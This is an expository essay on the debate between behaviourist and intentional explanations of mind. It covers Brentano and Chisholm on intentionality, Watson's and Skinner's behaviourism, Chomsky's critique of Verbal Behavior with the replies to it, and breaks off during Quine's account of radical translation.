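# Behaviourist and Intentional Explanations of Mind: Skinner, Quine, Sellars, Chomsky and the Case of Neural Networks

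## What the dispute is about

Behaviourism is a family of views that explain or define the mental in terms of behaviour and its circumstances, without appealing to inner mental causes. Intentional explanation, which is more familiar, explains what people do by what they believe and want. Psychologists and philosophers argued over the two for much of the twentieth century. The main figures are the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the philosophers W. V. Quine, Wilfrid Sellars, Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who attacked behaviourism without joining its usual opponents. They disagree mostly about method, specifically what an explanation of behaviour has to mention. The dispute has come up again over artificial neural networks because experimenters can measure and alter their inner states.

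A woman leaving her house on a grey morning picks up an umbrella. Why does she do it?

One answer lies in her past. On earlier grey mornings she sometimes took an umbrella and stayed dry, and sometimes left it behind and got soaked. Staying dry reinforced taking the umbrella, meaning it made her more likely to take one the next time the sky was grey. This morning the grey sky and the umbrella were both in front of her. Someone who knew enough of her history and could see her surroundings might have predicted what she did without mentioning anything inside her.

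Or one could say that she tends to take an umbrella when the sky is grey. This attributes a disposition to her, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Salt that never gets wet is still soluble, because solubility concerns what the salt would do in water, and the woman likewise keeps her disposition while she is asleep or in the desert. Something in her body presumably underlies the tendency, but one can say she has it without knowing what that is.

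Most people would instead say that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Together, this belief and desire make her action reasonable as well as predictable.

A neuroscientist might describe a computation instead. Light from the sky produces a pattern of activity in her eyes, which her visual system transforms and combines with traces left in memory by earlier mornings. If the total passes some threshold, a command goes to the muscles of her arm. The neuroscientist may call one of these inner states a representation of rain, or may say only how the state arises, what it combines with and what it causes.

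All four answers could be true of the same woman on the same morning. The dispute is about which of them a science of behaviour needs, and whether some merely restate others. It depends on two questions that are easy to confuse.

The dispute is partly about whether explaining behaviour requires inner states. Explanations that appeal to a system's history or dispositions leave them out, while computational explanations need them. Explanations that appeal to belief and desire seem to need them too, but philosophers disagree about this. Some hold that having a belief is just having certain dispositions, and Dennett treats beliefs as something an observer ascribes to a whole system in order to predict its behaviour.

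The question of content is whether a theory that uses inner states must describe them by what they are about. The explanation from belief and desire depends on such descriptions. Her belief explains why she took the umbrella because it is a belief about rain, and a belief about train times would not explain it. The computational explanation seems not to need such descriptions. So a person can accept inner states and still deny that a science must describe them by what they are about. Chomsky holds roughly that position, which is why the dispute has more than two sides.

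### Aboutness

Intentionality is the technical name for being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as its nearest synonym. A memory of last winter or a fear of dogs has intentionality just as an intention to go out does, so the word has no special link with intending to act.

A representation is an inner state that stands in for something, or that a theory treats as doing so. Chomsky uses the word without implying that anything is represented, which has caused a good deal of confusion. The content of a representation is what it is about, or how it represents things as being, as distinct from the physical state that carries it. The sentence "it will rain" has the same content whether it is written in ink or in chalk. States of different kinds can also share a content, as when the woman believes that it will rain and a farmer hopes that it will.

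Such states differ in the role their content plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality explains this with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list. A shopper uses the list as instructions, while a detective following the shopper might write an identical list as a record. If the list doesn't match the basket, the shopper's mistake is in the shopping, but the detective's is in the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, since they are supposed to fit the world, while desires are like the shopper's.

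Modern discussion of intentionality starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wanted a criterion to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of the physical sciences. In 1874 he proposed that every mental phenomenon "includes something as an object within itself" and that no physical phenomenon does, a claim usually called Brentano's thesis. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. He called this feature "intentional inexistence", a phrase that has misled many readers. Crane points out in *Brentano on intentionality* that "inexistence" meant existence in the mental act, and that in 1874 Brentano was not thinking about how anyone can think of things that do not exist. He took up that problem later, observing in remarks published in 1911 that if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, whereas if someone thinks of something,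 only the thinker must exist.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), based his version of the thesis on this last contrast. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if none had existed, but he could not have sat in his tub without a tub. Similarly, the woman at the door can expect rain that never falls, but she cannot pick up an umbrella that is not there.

Chisholm then moved from states of mind to the sentences that describe them, and gave three tests for what he called an intentional sentence. A sentence passes the first test if it contains a name or description and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything fits that name or description, as with "Diogenes looked for an honest man". A sentence that contains a clause, such as "James believes there are tigers in India", passes the second if neither the sentence nor its denial implies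 that the clause is true or that it is false. A sentence passes the third if replacing a name or description in it with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false.

Chisholm used the tests to restate Brentano's thesis as a claim about vocabulary. He claimed that we never need intentional sentences to describe what is merely physical, but that to describe believing, wanting or perceiving we need either such sentences or special terms that we don't need elsewhere. He argued that the sentence "the cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" can be replaced with a non-intentional one about which keys you press and what the slip then shows. He thought that no such replacement was available for the sentence "the man takes something to be a deer". We could say that the man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but we need that phrase only to describe minds.

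Brentano had said nothing about vocabulary. Crane complains that Chisholm turned Brentano's thesis about phenomena into one about the logic of certain verbs, and that he used it, as Brentano had not, to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The complaint is fair as history, but Chisholm's version matters more for what follows because Quine took it up and put it to a very different use.

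A sentence is "intensional" (with an s, as distinct from "intentional") if replacing one term in it with another term for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. This is Chisholm's third test. In his example, most Americans knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was the one in command. Eisenhower was also the man who would succeed Truman as president, but it is false that most Americans knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was the one in command. The name and the description refer to the same person, but replacing one with the other makes the sentence false because what people knew depended on how they thought of him.

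So intensionality is a feature of sentences, and intentionality is a feature of whatever is about something, such as the knowledge those Americans had. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A soldier who saw Eisenhower in 1944 saw the man who was to succeed Truman, whether or not he had any idea of it. If seeing someone is a state directed at an object, then the report that the soldier saw Eisenhower describes an intentional state but is not intensional. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a novelist who wrote under two names.) Statements about laws of nature show the opposite combination. Suppose it is a law that all Ps are Q, and that exactly the same things are Q as are R, but only by accident. It does not follow that it is a law that all Ps are R. The statement of the law is therefore sensitive to substitution, although a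 law of nature is not about anything in the way that a belief is.

### Three behaviourisms

Early experimental psychologists thought they could study inner states simply by introspection. In the tradition of Wilhelm Wundt, trained observers reported on their own experience, which psychologists hoped to analyse into basic constituents, much as chemists analyse compounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, this approach failed mainly because laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. For instance, observers could not agree on whether all thoughts involve mental images.

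John B. Watson's manifesto, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), centred on this failure. Watson wrote that when an experiment fails to repeat in physics or chemistry, people suspect the apparatus or the purity of the materials, but in psychology they blame the observer's lack of training in introspection. He doubted that any psychologist could list the attributes of a sensation that three colleagues from other schools would accept, and he expected psychologists to be having the same arguments in two hundred years unless they gave up introspection.

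Watson worked on animals, and he resented colleagues repeatedly asking what this had to do with human psychology. He also resented the convention of ending a study of how an animal learned with guesses about what its consciousness contained. Meanwhile, laboratories that ignored consciousness were getting results that others could repeat. Ivan Pavlov had shown that a dog will salivate at the sound of a bell alone once the bell has accompanied food often enough, and Edward Thorndike had shown that cats gradually solve puzzles faster with practice. Watson proposed to study human beings in the same way, with the goal of predicting and controlling behaviour. He wanted psychologists to stop using words such as "consciousness", "mind" and "content".

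His programme contained several claims that later writers pulled apart, and a toothache is a convenient case for seeing how they differ.

Methodological behaviourism, taken narrowly, is the claim that only public behaviour counts as evidence. Only the sufferer can inspect a toothache, but anyone can record that he groans, holds his jaw and telephones the dentist. The rule leaves open whether the toothache is real and whether some inner state causes the groaning. Edward Tolman, a leading behaviourist of the generation after Watson, took his data from the behaviour of rats in mazes and explained it by a "cognitive-like map of the environment" that the rat builds up inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* uses the label for a stricter rule that excludes mental states and internal information processing from psychology altogether. Watson wanted the stricter rule, but most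 opponents of behaviourism also accept the narrower demand for behavioural evidence.

Logical behaviourism, also called analytical behaviourism, is a claim about meaning. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behavior*, sums it up as the view that all talk of mental events translates into talk of "actual or potential overt behaviour". Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel reached it in the 1930s from logical positivism, the doctrine that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the observations that would verify it. According to an editor's note in Hempel (2000), Hempel held that "Otto has a toothache" is logically equivalent to some physical sentence, which empirical research must identify. That sentence could mention the state of Otto's body as well as his behaviour. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) examines how people ordinarily use mental words, rather than trying to rewrite psychology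 as physics, and argues that many of these words express dispositions.

On this view, to say that the woman believes it will rain is to say what she would do in various situations, such as take an umbrella, bring in the washing, or answer "yes" if asked whether it will rain. It is not to describe a hidden state that comes before these acts. If taking the umbrella is part of believing it will rain, the belief cannot also cause her to take it, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about a man who believes that he has a dental appointment and turns up on time.

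Radical behaviourism is Skinner's name for his own view, and its distinctive claim is about causes. Skinner accepted that inner experience exists, though many people assume he denied it. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he insists that his toothache is "just as physical as my typewriter, though not public", and that an objective science can study how a person acquires the words to describe it. Watson, by contrast, wanted psychology to discard all reference to consciousness. Writers use the labels differently. *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific* (Gallistel, 1998) traces both the methodological and the radical form back to Watson's 1913 paper, and other authors call any psychology of external stimuli and learning histories "radical".

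Skinner refused to explain behaviour by private events. Suppose a woman silently says to herself, "it's going to rain", and then reaches for her umbrella. For Skinner, the silent remark is also something she does, and like the reaching, it has causes in her history and surroundings. A psychologist who explains the reaching by the remark still has to explain the remark. In 1953 Skinner wrote that the objection to inner states "is not that they do not exist, but that they ..." (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

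## Skinner's account of behaviour and Chomsky's review of it

Skinner came to regard inner states as irrelevant because, in his laboratory work, he could predict and change an animal's behaviour without mentioning them.

Skinner's standard apparatus was a box with a bar on one wall. When a rat presses the bar, a food pellet drops into a tray and an instrument records the press. A hungry rat soon presses the bar, if only by accident, and once it has eaten the pellet it presses more often. He called a stimulus with this effect a reinforcer. He called bar-pressing an operant, meaning behaviour that an animal produces without any obvious stimulus and that becomes more or less frequent depending on its consequences. Operant conditioning is learning of this kind.

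Pavlov's dogs learned something different, because salivating at the bell did not produce the food. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, Skinner held that Pavlov's procedure can attach an existing response to a new stimulus but cannot teach a new response. He also thought that simple reflexes make up only a very small fraction of what an organism does.

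Suppose now that pressing the bar produces food only when a light flashes. The rat comes to press only when it sees the light. The light marks the occasions on which pressing produces food, and Skinner called such a signal a discriminative stimulus. It does not force the rat to press the way a puff of air forces an eye to blink. The grey sky has the same role for the woman with the umbrella.

Experimenters can also use a method called shaping to build up behaviour that an animal would almost never produce unprompted. To get a rat to hold the bar down for three seconds, they first reward any press. The presses vary in length, and once the rat is pressing steadily, the experimenters reward only the longer ones. As longer presses become common, they raise the requirement again. A patient experimenter can use this method to teach a rat or a pigeon surprisingly complicated behaviour quite quickly.

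Skinner also varied how often pressing the lever produced a food pellet. A rat that has received pellets only occasionally will usually keep pressing longer after they stop than one that received a pellet for every press. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) thought this work on intermittent reinforcement was probably Skinner's most original contribution to the study of animals, and he never disputed the laboratory results.

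They make a good case for the programme because they deal with behaviour that looks purposeful. The rat seems to press the bar in order to get food. Food that has not yet arrived cannot cause the pressing, so the usual explanation is that the rat has food in mind as a goal. Skinner's explanation was that the rat presses because earlier presses produced food, much as a species has sharp teeth because its sharper-toothed ancestors left more offspring. He extended the account to people through secondary reinforcers, which come to strengthen behaviour because they have accompanied food or some other basic reinforcer. Chimpanzees will learn complex tasks to earn tokens that they can exchange for food, and Skinner thought that money and approval work on people in the same way.

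### Skipping inner causes

Skinner set out his case against inner causes in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), using the example of an animal that goes without water, becomes thirsty and drinks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can explain what an animal does while staying wholly inside it. Thirst has a cause too, and here the cause is a period without water.
2. If going without water reliably produces thirst, and thirst reliably produces drinking, then going without water reliably produces drinking. A psychologist can state that relation directly.
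3. If the only evidence of thirst is that the animal drinks, then "it drinks because it is thirsty" describes the drinking twice and explains nothing.
4. If the evidence of thirst is that the animal has had no water, then the explanation still rests on the lack of water.
5. Experimenters cannot reach in and adjust the thirst itself. Anyone who wants to control the drinking has to control the water.

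So the psychologist can relate drinking to deprivation without referring to thirst. Skinner conceded that someone with independent information about the thirst could predict the drinking without knowing the animal's history, and that this would be an advantage, because the thirst exists now while the history is over. But he thought such information was rarely, if ever, available.

The step from reliable links to a reliable chain is sound, but it shows only that some relation holds between an animal's past and its behaviour. Skinner also wanted psychologists to be able to find that relation, and state it in a usable form, while ignoring everything in between. The psychologist Neal Miller, in *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts* (1959), considered three ways of making a rat thirsty (withholding water, feeding it dry food and injecting it with salt solution) and three measures of thirst (how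 much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, and how much bitter quinine it takes to stop it drinking). A psychologist who leaves out thirst needs nine relations, one for each pairing of a treatment with a measure. A psychologist who includes thirst needs only six, one for each treatment and one for each measure, and can also predict that the three measures will rise and fall together whichever treatment the rat has had. That prediction could turn out false, so including thirst adds a testable claim to the theory.

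The same example shows that the charge of circularity has limits. Someone who infers a rat's thirst from its drinking explains nothing if they use the thirst only to explain that drinking. But they have learned something from the inference if they also use it to predict that the rat will tolerate quinine.

Hempel, who had been a logical behaviourist in the 1930s, gave the argument a general form in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). Scientists posit unobservable things to connect observable ones. If the posits succeed, scientists could state the connections directly and drop the posits, and if they fail, they are no use. This argument would make electrons and genes as dispensable as thirst, which is a reason to suspect it.

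Hempel granted part of this argument. The logician William Craig had proved that for any suitably formalised theory one can construct a substitute that uses only observational terms and has the same observational consequences. But the substitute usually needs infinitely many axioms, and one needs the original theory to construct it. Hempel's main objection was that scientists do more with theories than deduce one observation from another. He asked the reader to treat "white phosphorus" as a theoretical term. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30 degrees Celsius. A chemist whose sample has the first three properties cannot deduce that it is white phosphorus, since another substance might share them, but can reasonably infer that it is and predict that it will ignite on a hot day. The theory has no law that connects the smell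 with the fire without using the term.

This refutes the claim that a science of behaviour can always leave out inner causes without losing anything. It doesn't settle which inner causes are useful in explanations, and Skinner's complaints about particular ones were often fair. For example, saying that a man smokes a lot because he has a smoking habit only repeats that he smokes a lot.

### Verbal Behavior

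Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, traces Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* to a conversation in 1934 with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Whitehead told Skinner that behaviourism might account for everything except language, and challenged him to explain the remark "No black scorpion is falling upon this table". This is difficult because no scorpion is there to act as a stimulus. Skinner began an outline that night, worked on it intermittently for over twenty years, and published the book in 1957.

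Skinner defined verbal behaviour as behaviour that other people reinforce. If a thirsty man walks to the tap, the water reinforces his walking without anyone's help. If he says "water, please", the words work only because a listener fetches the glass. Skinner then classified utterances by what controls them, and paid little attention to their grammar or meaning.

One of Skinner's two main classes of verbal behaviour was the mand, a word he took from "command" and "demand". A mand is an utterance that deprivation or an unpleasant condition controls and a characteristic consequence reinforces. "Pass the salt" is a mand because salt has usually followed it. The other class was the tact, an utterance that a particular object or event, or a property of one, evokes or makes more likely. A child who says "doll" on seeing a doll is tacting. The doll is the discriminative stimulus, like the light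 in the rat's box, and the parents' approval maintains the response. The same word can belong to either class. "Water" is a mand when a thirsty man says it and a tact when a plumber says it while looking at a damp ceiling.

The distinction is useful in teaching, because a child who can name a biscuit may still have to learn to ask for one. According to *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming*, Skinner's book produced far less basic research than his work with animals did, but it was fundamental to methods of helping young children with language delays.

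Skinner added further classes for imitating, for reading aloud and for answering one set of words with another, as when someone says "Paris" on hearing "capital of France". His most ambitious class, the autoclitic, was a response to the speaker's own other responses and was supposed to cover grammar. If Sam has rented a leaky boat, the situation evokes "rent", "boat", "leak" and "Sam", and autoclitic responses supply the order, the endings and the small words.

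The book reports almost no experiments. Skinner had collected data on verbal behaviour but left them out because he could not find experiments for most of the analysis. Palmer explains that Skinner meant the book to interpret everyday facts using principles he had established elsewhere under simpler conditions. Skinner compared this with astronomy, where nobody experiments on stars.

### Stimulus and response

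In a lecture included as a supplement in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's edition of *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner recalled receiving a 55-page typescript in 1958 from someone he had never heard of. He read half a dozen pages, decided that it missed the point, and stopped. It was Chomsky's review of the book, which the journal *Language* published the following year. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale gave the fullest answer in 1970, in a paper that *Language* rejected and the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* published. Chomsky replied to it in a footnote.

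Chomsky argues that each of Skinner's terms either keeps its laboratory meaning and covers almost nothing that people say, or is used more loosely and becomes a vaguer name for something we already had a word for. He repeated the point decades later to Virués-Ortega in *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later* (2006).

Chomsky accused Skinner of using "stimulus" and "response" in a narrow sense to show that his system was scientific and in a broad sense to show that it covered language. In the broad sense, a stimulus is any physical event that the animal could react to, even a door slam that a rat ignores, and a response is any part of the animal's behaviour. Psychologists have not shown that responses in this sense depend lawfully on stimuli, because attention and whim make too much difference. In the narrow sense, the words apply only where a lawful relation holds. Behaviour is then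 lawful by definition, but most of what the animal does no longer counts as behaviour. Skinner had adopted the narrow definition in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), where he required smooth and reproducible curves.

MacCorquodale thought Chomsky's argument implied that the laws of nature differ inside and outside the laboratory. He held that psychologists should assume a principle is general until it fails. Palmer adds that, by Chomsky's standard, Newton's laws would be false outside the laboratory if taken literally, and rules of thumb for craftsmen if taken loosely.

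But Chomsky's objection does not require two sets of laws, because even if the laws of conditioning held everywhere, we might still be unable to say which events in a conversation are the stimuli. An astronomer who applies Newton's laws to a comet can measure its position first, whereas Skinner's reader usually has to guess the corresponding facts about a speaker. Palmer is right that interpretation is a legitimate part of science, but results with rats cannot show that a particular interpretation of a remark is correct.

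The problem is easiest to see in Skinner's account of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". He attributed the response to "extremely subtle properties" of the painting. Chomsky asked what would have happened if the person had said "tilted", or "clashes with the wallpaper", or "remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would have to say that some other property of the painting controlled each of those. Similarly, if someone looks at a red chair and says "red", the stimulus is its redness, and if they say "chair", the stimulus is whatever makes it a chair. Objects have as many properties as we have descriptions for them, so we can always find a suitable stimulus, but only after the person has spoken. Chomsky concluded that Skinner had moved the stimulus out of the physical world and back into the speaker.

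MacCorquodale complained that Chomsky never mentions multiple causation in the review, though Skinner discusses it throughout his book. On Skinner's account, what a viewer says about a painting depends on the listener and the rest of the circumstances as well as on the painting. This is a good answer for some cases. A visitor whom a guide has just asked about schools of painting will probably say "Dutch", and a man hanging the picture in his hall will probably say "tilted". An experimenter could even identify the stimulus independently of any one response, by showing people hundreds of paintings and varying one feature at a time to find out which features prompt "Dutch". However, this depends on someone arranging the circumstances. The remark about the camping trip depends on what the picture happened to bring to mind, and the observer learns that only from the remark. Most conversation is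 more like this than like answering the guide's question, so Chomsky's objection stands for most of what Skinner wanted to explain.

The objection is stronger when the object is absent. Chomsky remarked that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", though neither the man nor the city had ever stimulated him. Skinner treated "there was an elephant at the zoo" as a response to current stimuli, including events inside the speaker. This is in effect also his answer to Whitehead's scorpion example, and it relies heavily on private stimuli that no one else can check. Skinner's account has a similar difficulty with listeners. It holds that a man looks round when he hears "fox" because looking round at that word has been followed by the sight of a fox, and because he has some interest in seeing one. But a man who has never seen a fox, and doesn't care to, may also look round.

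### Response strength

In the laboratory, the strength of an operant is the rate at which the animal keeps responding after the experimenter stops reinforcing it. In *Verbal Behavior*, strength is the probability that a speaker will emit a response, and Skinner's evidence for it includes loudness, pitch, speed and immediate repetition. He observed that if we exclaim "Beautiful!" when shown a prized painting, the owner will notice the speed and energy of the exclamation. Chomsky questioned whether shrieking the word repeatedly would therefore be the way to impress the owner. He argued that murmuring it after looking in silence for a while might impress the owner just as much, although Skinner's measures would class this as a very weak response.

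Chomsky thought Skinner was using "probability" as a more respectable word for belief, interest and intention. Skinner had described confirming a scientific statement as bringing in additional variables to increase its probability. Chomsky said that, taken literally, this means one could confirm a theory by aiming machine guns at a crowd and telling them to shout it.

Palmer calls this deliberately obtuse, and he is right about the machine-gun example. As Palmer describes the passage Chomsky mocks, whether something confirms a statement for a person depends on their past experience with that kind of evidence, including how reliable the speakers have been. An eyewitness report counts for more than a repetition of someone else's words, and a crowd shouting at gunpoint would count for very little.

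Chomsky said he could not see how Skinner could treat frequency as the evidence for strength while warning that frequency misleads. MacCorquodale also had an answer to this, and rightly replied that Chomsky had confused overall probability with momentary probability. A person may say "fire" only twice in a lifetime and still be almost certain to say it on seeing the curtains burning. The word's overall frequency is low because fires are rare, but its momentary probability, which is what Skinner cared about, is high.

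It does not settle how to measure strength when the signs disagree, as they do when the visitor murmurs. Skinner admitted that the signs can disagree but did not think it mattered much, because everyone in the culture understands them. His answer relies on the ordinary understanding of people that his vocabulary was supposed to improve on. Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who continue Skinner's work, disagree about response strength. According to *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, several of them reject the concept because it has failed to predict or explain behaviour, while Palmer defends it as doing more good than harm.

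### Reinforcement

Skinner's basic law is that the strength of an operant increases if a reinforcing stimulus follows it. He also defined a reinforcing stimulus as one that produces this increase, which, Chomsky noted, makes the law a tautology. Chomsky allowed that the definition is perfectly appropriate for studying schedules of reinforcement, where the experimenter already knows that pellets are reinforcing and wants to know how their timing affects behaviour.

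Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had suggested a remedy in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). A psychologist who finds that something strengthens one response can predict that it will strengthen others too. If water strengthens bar-pressing in a thirsty rat, it should also strengthen turning left in a maze, and this prediction could turn out to be false. So the law need not be empty if the psychologist can identify the reinforcer and present it again.

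Most of the examples Chomsky takes from *Verbal Behavior* fail that condition. Skinner says that a child is reinforced automatically by making the sound of an aeroplane, an artist by the effects of his works on other people, and a writer by readers who may live centuries later. A parent is reinforced by hearing words that are not there in a baby's babble. In these examples the reinforcer may never reach the person, or may not even exist, and the person need only imagine it or hope for it. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" was being used in place of "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and "X wishes that Y were the case", and that it blurred the differences between them.

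Chomsky made the same complaint about the deprivation that is supposed to control a mand. A rat's deprivation can be measured in hours without food, but it is unclear what a man has been deprived of when he says "give me the book" or "let me fix it". Even when he says "pass the salt", we infer that he was short of salt from the fact that he asked for it. Chomsky also joked that on Skinner's theory nobody could respond properly to "your money or your life" without having been killed before. This is unfair, since the passage he was discussing allows a threat to acquire its force from earlier threats and injuries.

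Skinner never wrote a formal reply, but Palmer quotes a note Skinner wrote about a later version of Chomsky's argument. Chomsky had written that when Skinner calls a hobby reinforcing, he surely cannot mean that it makes the behaviour leading to it more probable, and must mean that we enjoy it. Skinner answered that he meant precisely that the behaviour becomes more probable, not that we enjoy the hobby.

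His answer gives the claim some content, since one could stop a stamp collector from receiving any stamps and see whether he goes on writing to dealers. But it does not work for the example of the writer. Reinforcement works through past consequences, so readers in the next century cannot strengthen anything an author does in this one. A behaviourist can appeal instead to praise the author received earlier, but then has to show that the praise made the difference. In his 1973 footnote, Chomsky said that MacCorquodale had mostly defended Skinner by finding vacuous readings of his claims, when their vacuity was the point in dispute. This is too harsh on Skinner's treatment of hobbies, but it seems right about most of the examples in *Verbal Behavior*, where nobody has identified a reinforcer apart from the behaviour.

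### What the speaker contributes

Chomsky accepted Skinner's aim of finding a function from an organism's past inputs to its present responses, which he said was simply the problem that everyone who studies behaviour faces. He objected to Skinner's view that the function is simple and that the speaker contributes very little to it.

Some of Chomsky's evidence came from animals. Monkeys will keep solving discrimination problems when the only reward is to look out of a window for thirty seconds, and rats can learn the layout of a maze before they find any food in it. These results were a problem for psychologists who held that reinforcement must reduce a drive such as hunger. Skinner rejected that theory, as Chomsky himself noted in a parenthesis, and MacCorquodale and others complained that this part of the review criticised a view Skinner did not hold. For Skinner, a view from a window is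 a reinforcer if it strengthens behaviour, whether or not it satisfies a drive.

Some young birds learn without reward to direct complex behaviour towards the kind of animal they meet at a critical early age, often long before they can show what they have learned. A nestling thrush at first gapes when something jars the nest, and later gapes towards the part of a moving object that corresponds to the parent's head. The later response appears to mature without learning, although one could easily invent a history of reinforcement to explain it. Chomsky thought that a child's ability to pick out the sounds that matter in the surrounding speech might develop in the same way, and that a plausible story about reinforcement is no evidence that the reinforcement occurred.

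Skinner claimed that the community shapes a child's speech through careful reinforcement. Chomsky objected that immigrants' children pick up fluent speech from other children in the street, while their parents try harder and still struggle. Critics have since treated the point as decisive. According to *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, textbooks on language development often present the debate as if Chomsky won, and Skinner did overstate his case.

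Chomsky's most lasting argument is about new sentences. People constantly produce and understand sentences they have never met, so nobody can have reinforced those sentences in particular. A behaviourist will say that the speaker generalises from similar sentences, as a pigeon trained to peck at a green disc will peck at a bluish one, but this explanation requires an account of what makes two sentences similar. Chomsky compared "friendly young dogs seem harmless" with "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". The two have the same grammatical frame, meaning the same endings in the same places, but only the first is English. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" also share a frame, yet if we replace "can be" with a plain verb, the first sentence takes "are" and the second takes "is". English speakers handle these differences without effort, so they must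 be relying on something other than the visible pattern. Chomsky proposed that each speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language, and that we recognise a new sentence because our grammar generates it.

MacCorquodale replied that a psychologist need not know how the "internal structure" works, as long as it produces lawful relations between a speaker's circumstances and his speech. He added that we predict complex behaviour without knowing about internal processes all the time. An earlier defender, Wiest, had written in 1967 that linguists were entitled to call certain regularities in speech "grammar", but that internal rules were an inference those regularities did not require.

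This is the thirst argument again, and Hempel's answer applies to it. If psychologists already had the lawful relations, they could perhaps state them without mentioning a grammar. But they did not have them, and the relations they knew about, between reinforcement and the rate of a simple response, do not distinguish the two sentences about nuisances. In everyday life, people mostly predict what others will do by asking what they believe and want, so the success of these predictions does not support Skinner's vocabulary. Wiest makes the better point that the facts about sentences show that speakers are sensitive to structure below the surface, but do not by themselves show that any particular set of rules is inside the speaker's head.

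Chomsky suggested that much of this ability is innate, but more tentatively than readers might expect from his later reputation. He called the idea speculation and said that no evidence or argument yet supported any specific claim about how much the environment and the child each contribute.

### Place's defence

Palmer concedes that principles from the animal laboratory might not extend to language, as the review argued, and he thinks only further research can settle whether they do. The British philosopher Ullin Place tried to save behaviourism by giving up more of Skinner's views. *The Chomsky-Place Correspondence 1993-1994* (Chomsky and Place, 2000) contains edited letters in which each man tried to tell the other what behaviourism was.

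Place listed five principles of behaviourism. Two concern science in general: it rests on publicly observable facts, and every science studies how something behaves. The other three are that psychologists should avoid mentalistic explanation, at least for creatures without language; that children learn to speak by the same process that shapes other skills in animals; and that most ordinary mental words refer to dispositions or to the events in which people acquire them. Chomsky answered that the two general principles described normal science and had nothing to do with behaviourism. He considered the ban on mentalism meaningless until someone said what mentalism was, the claim about children glaringly false, and the claim about mental words false as far as it was clear. Place objected that this defined behaviourism as whatever no behaviourist could defend. But he also called Skinner's classification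 of utterances by their controlling stimuli "appalling", and considered it a relic of the stimulus-response psychology that Skinner had almost entirely abandoned in 1938.

Place and Chomsky's most instructive disagreement was about dispositions. Place held that a person about to speak is disposed to produce any of a range of sentences that would serve the same purpose, and utters one of them. Chomsky replied, as he had to Quine, that if a disposition involves probabilities, then nearly every sentence has a vanishingly small one, and the only dispositions in language use are things like saying "hello!" on entering a room. Place answered that a disposition is always open-ended and need not pick out a particular sentence. This meets the objection about probability, but Place grouped the sentences in a range by the thought that they all express, so he had to use the notion of content to say what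 the speaker was disposed to do.

Place and Chomsky agreed on one matter. Place thought that talk of beliefs and desires was unsuitable for scientific theory, partly because it explains behaviour by quoting what the agent might say. That makes it useless for explaining how a child learns to speak, unless the child already has some inner language. Chomsky replied that he agreed with Skinner here. A sentence such as "The ball rolled down the hill" is of little use to a physicist, and he thought it would be a miracle if talk of beliefs and desires were any more useful to a psychologist.

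## Quine on meaning, belief and speech dispositions

Quine also thought that talk of beliefs and desires was unsuitable for strict science, but he reached this view by thinking about how people learn a language. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) starts from the claim that language is a social art. Children have to work out what to say, and when, from cues that other people can observe too. A parent can correct a child who says "red" while looking at a blue cup, because the parent can also see the cup.

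Even words for private sensations depend on public cues at first. Adults cannot feel a child's pain, but they can see the fall or the wince, and they approve when the child says "ouch" on those occasions. Later the child says "ouch" about pains that nobody else can detect.

Quine inferred that we have no basis for comparing what people mean except their dispositions to respond overtly to stimulation that others can observe. He later wrote that a psychologist may choose whether to be a behaviourist, but that "in linguistics one has no choice". In *Mental States are like Diseases*, Verhaegh thinks this remark may best summarise Quine's commitment to behaviourism.

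### Stimulus meaning

Quine wanted to find out how far behaviour can determine meaning, so he imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people no outsider has ever met, with no dictionary or interpreter. He called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether the man agrees. To do this, the linguist needs to know which of the man's words means "yes". The linguist can repeat the man's remarks to him, and the word he usually answers with is probably "yes".

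The linguist also needs to know what prompted the answer. Suppose the linguist asks a man whether someone is away tracking a giraffe. He may say "yes" all day, whatever is in front of him, so the linguist learns nothing about the sentence from what the man sees when he answers. Quine therefore counted only stimulations that would change the answer.

By a visual stimulation he meant a changing pattern of light reaching the eyes, up to some maximum length, with a blindfold before and after. He chose light rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one. His definition then runs as follows:

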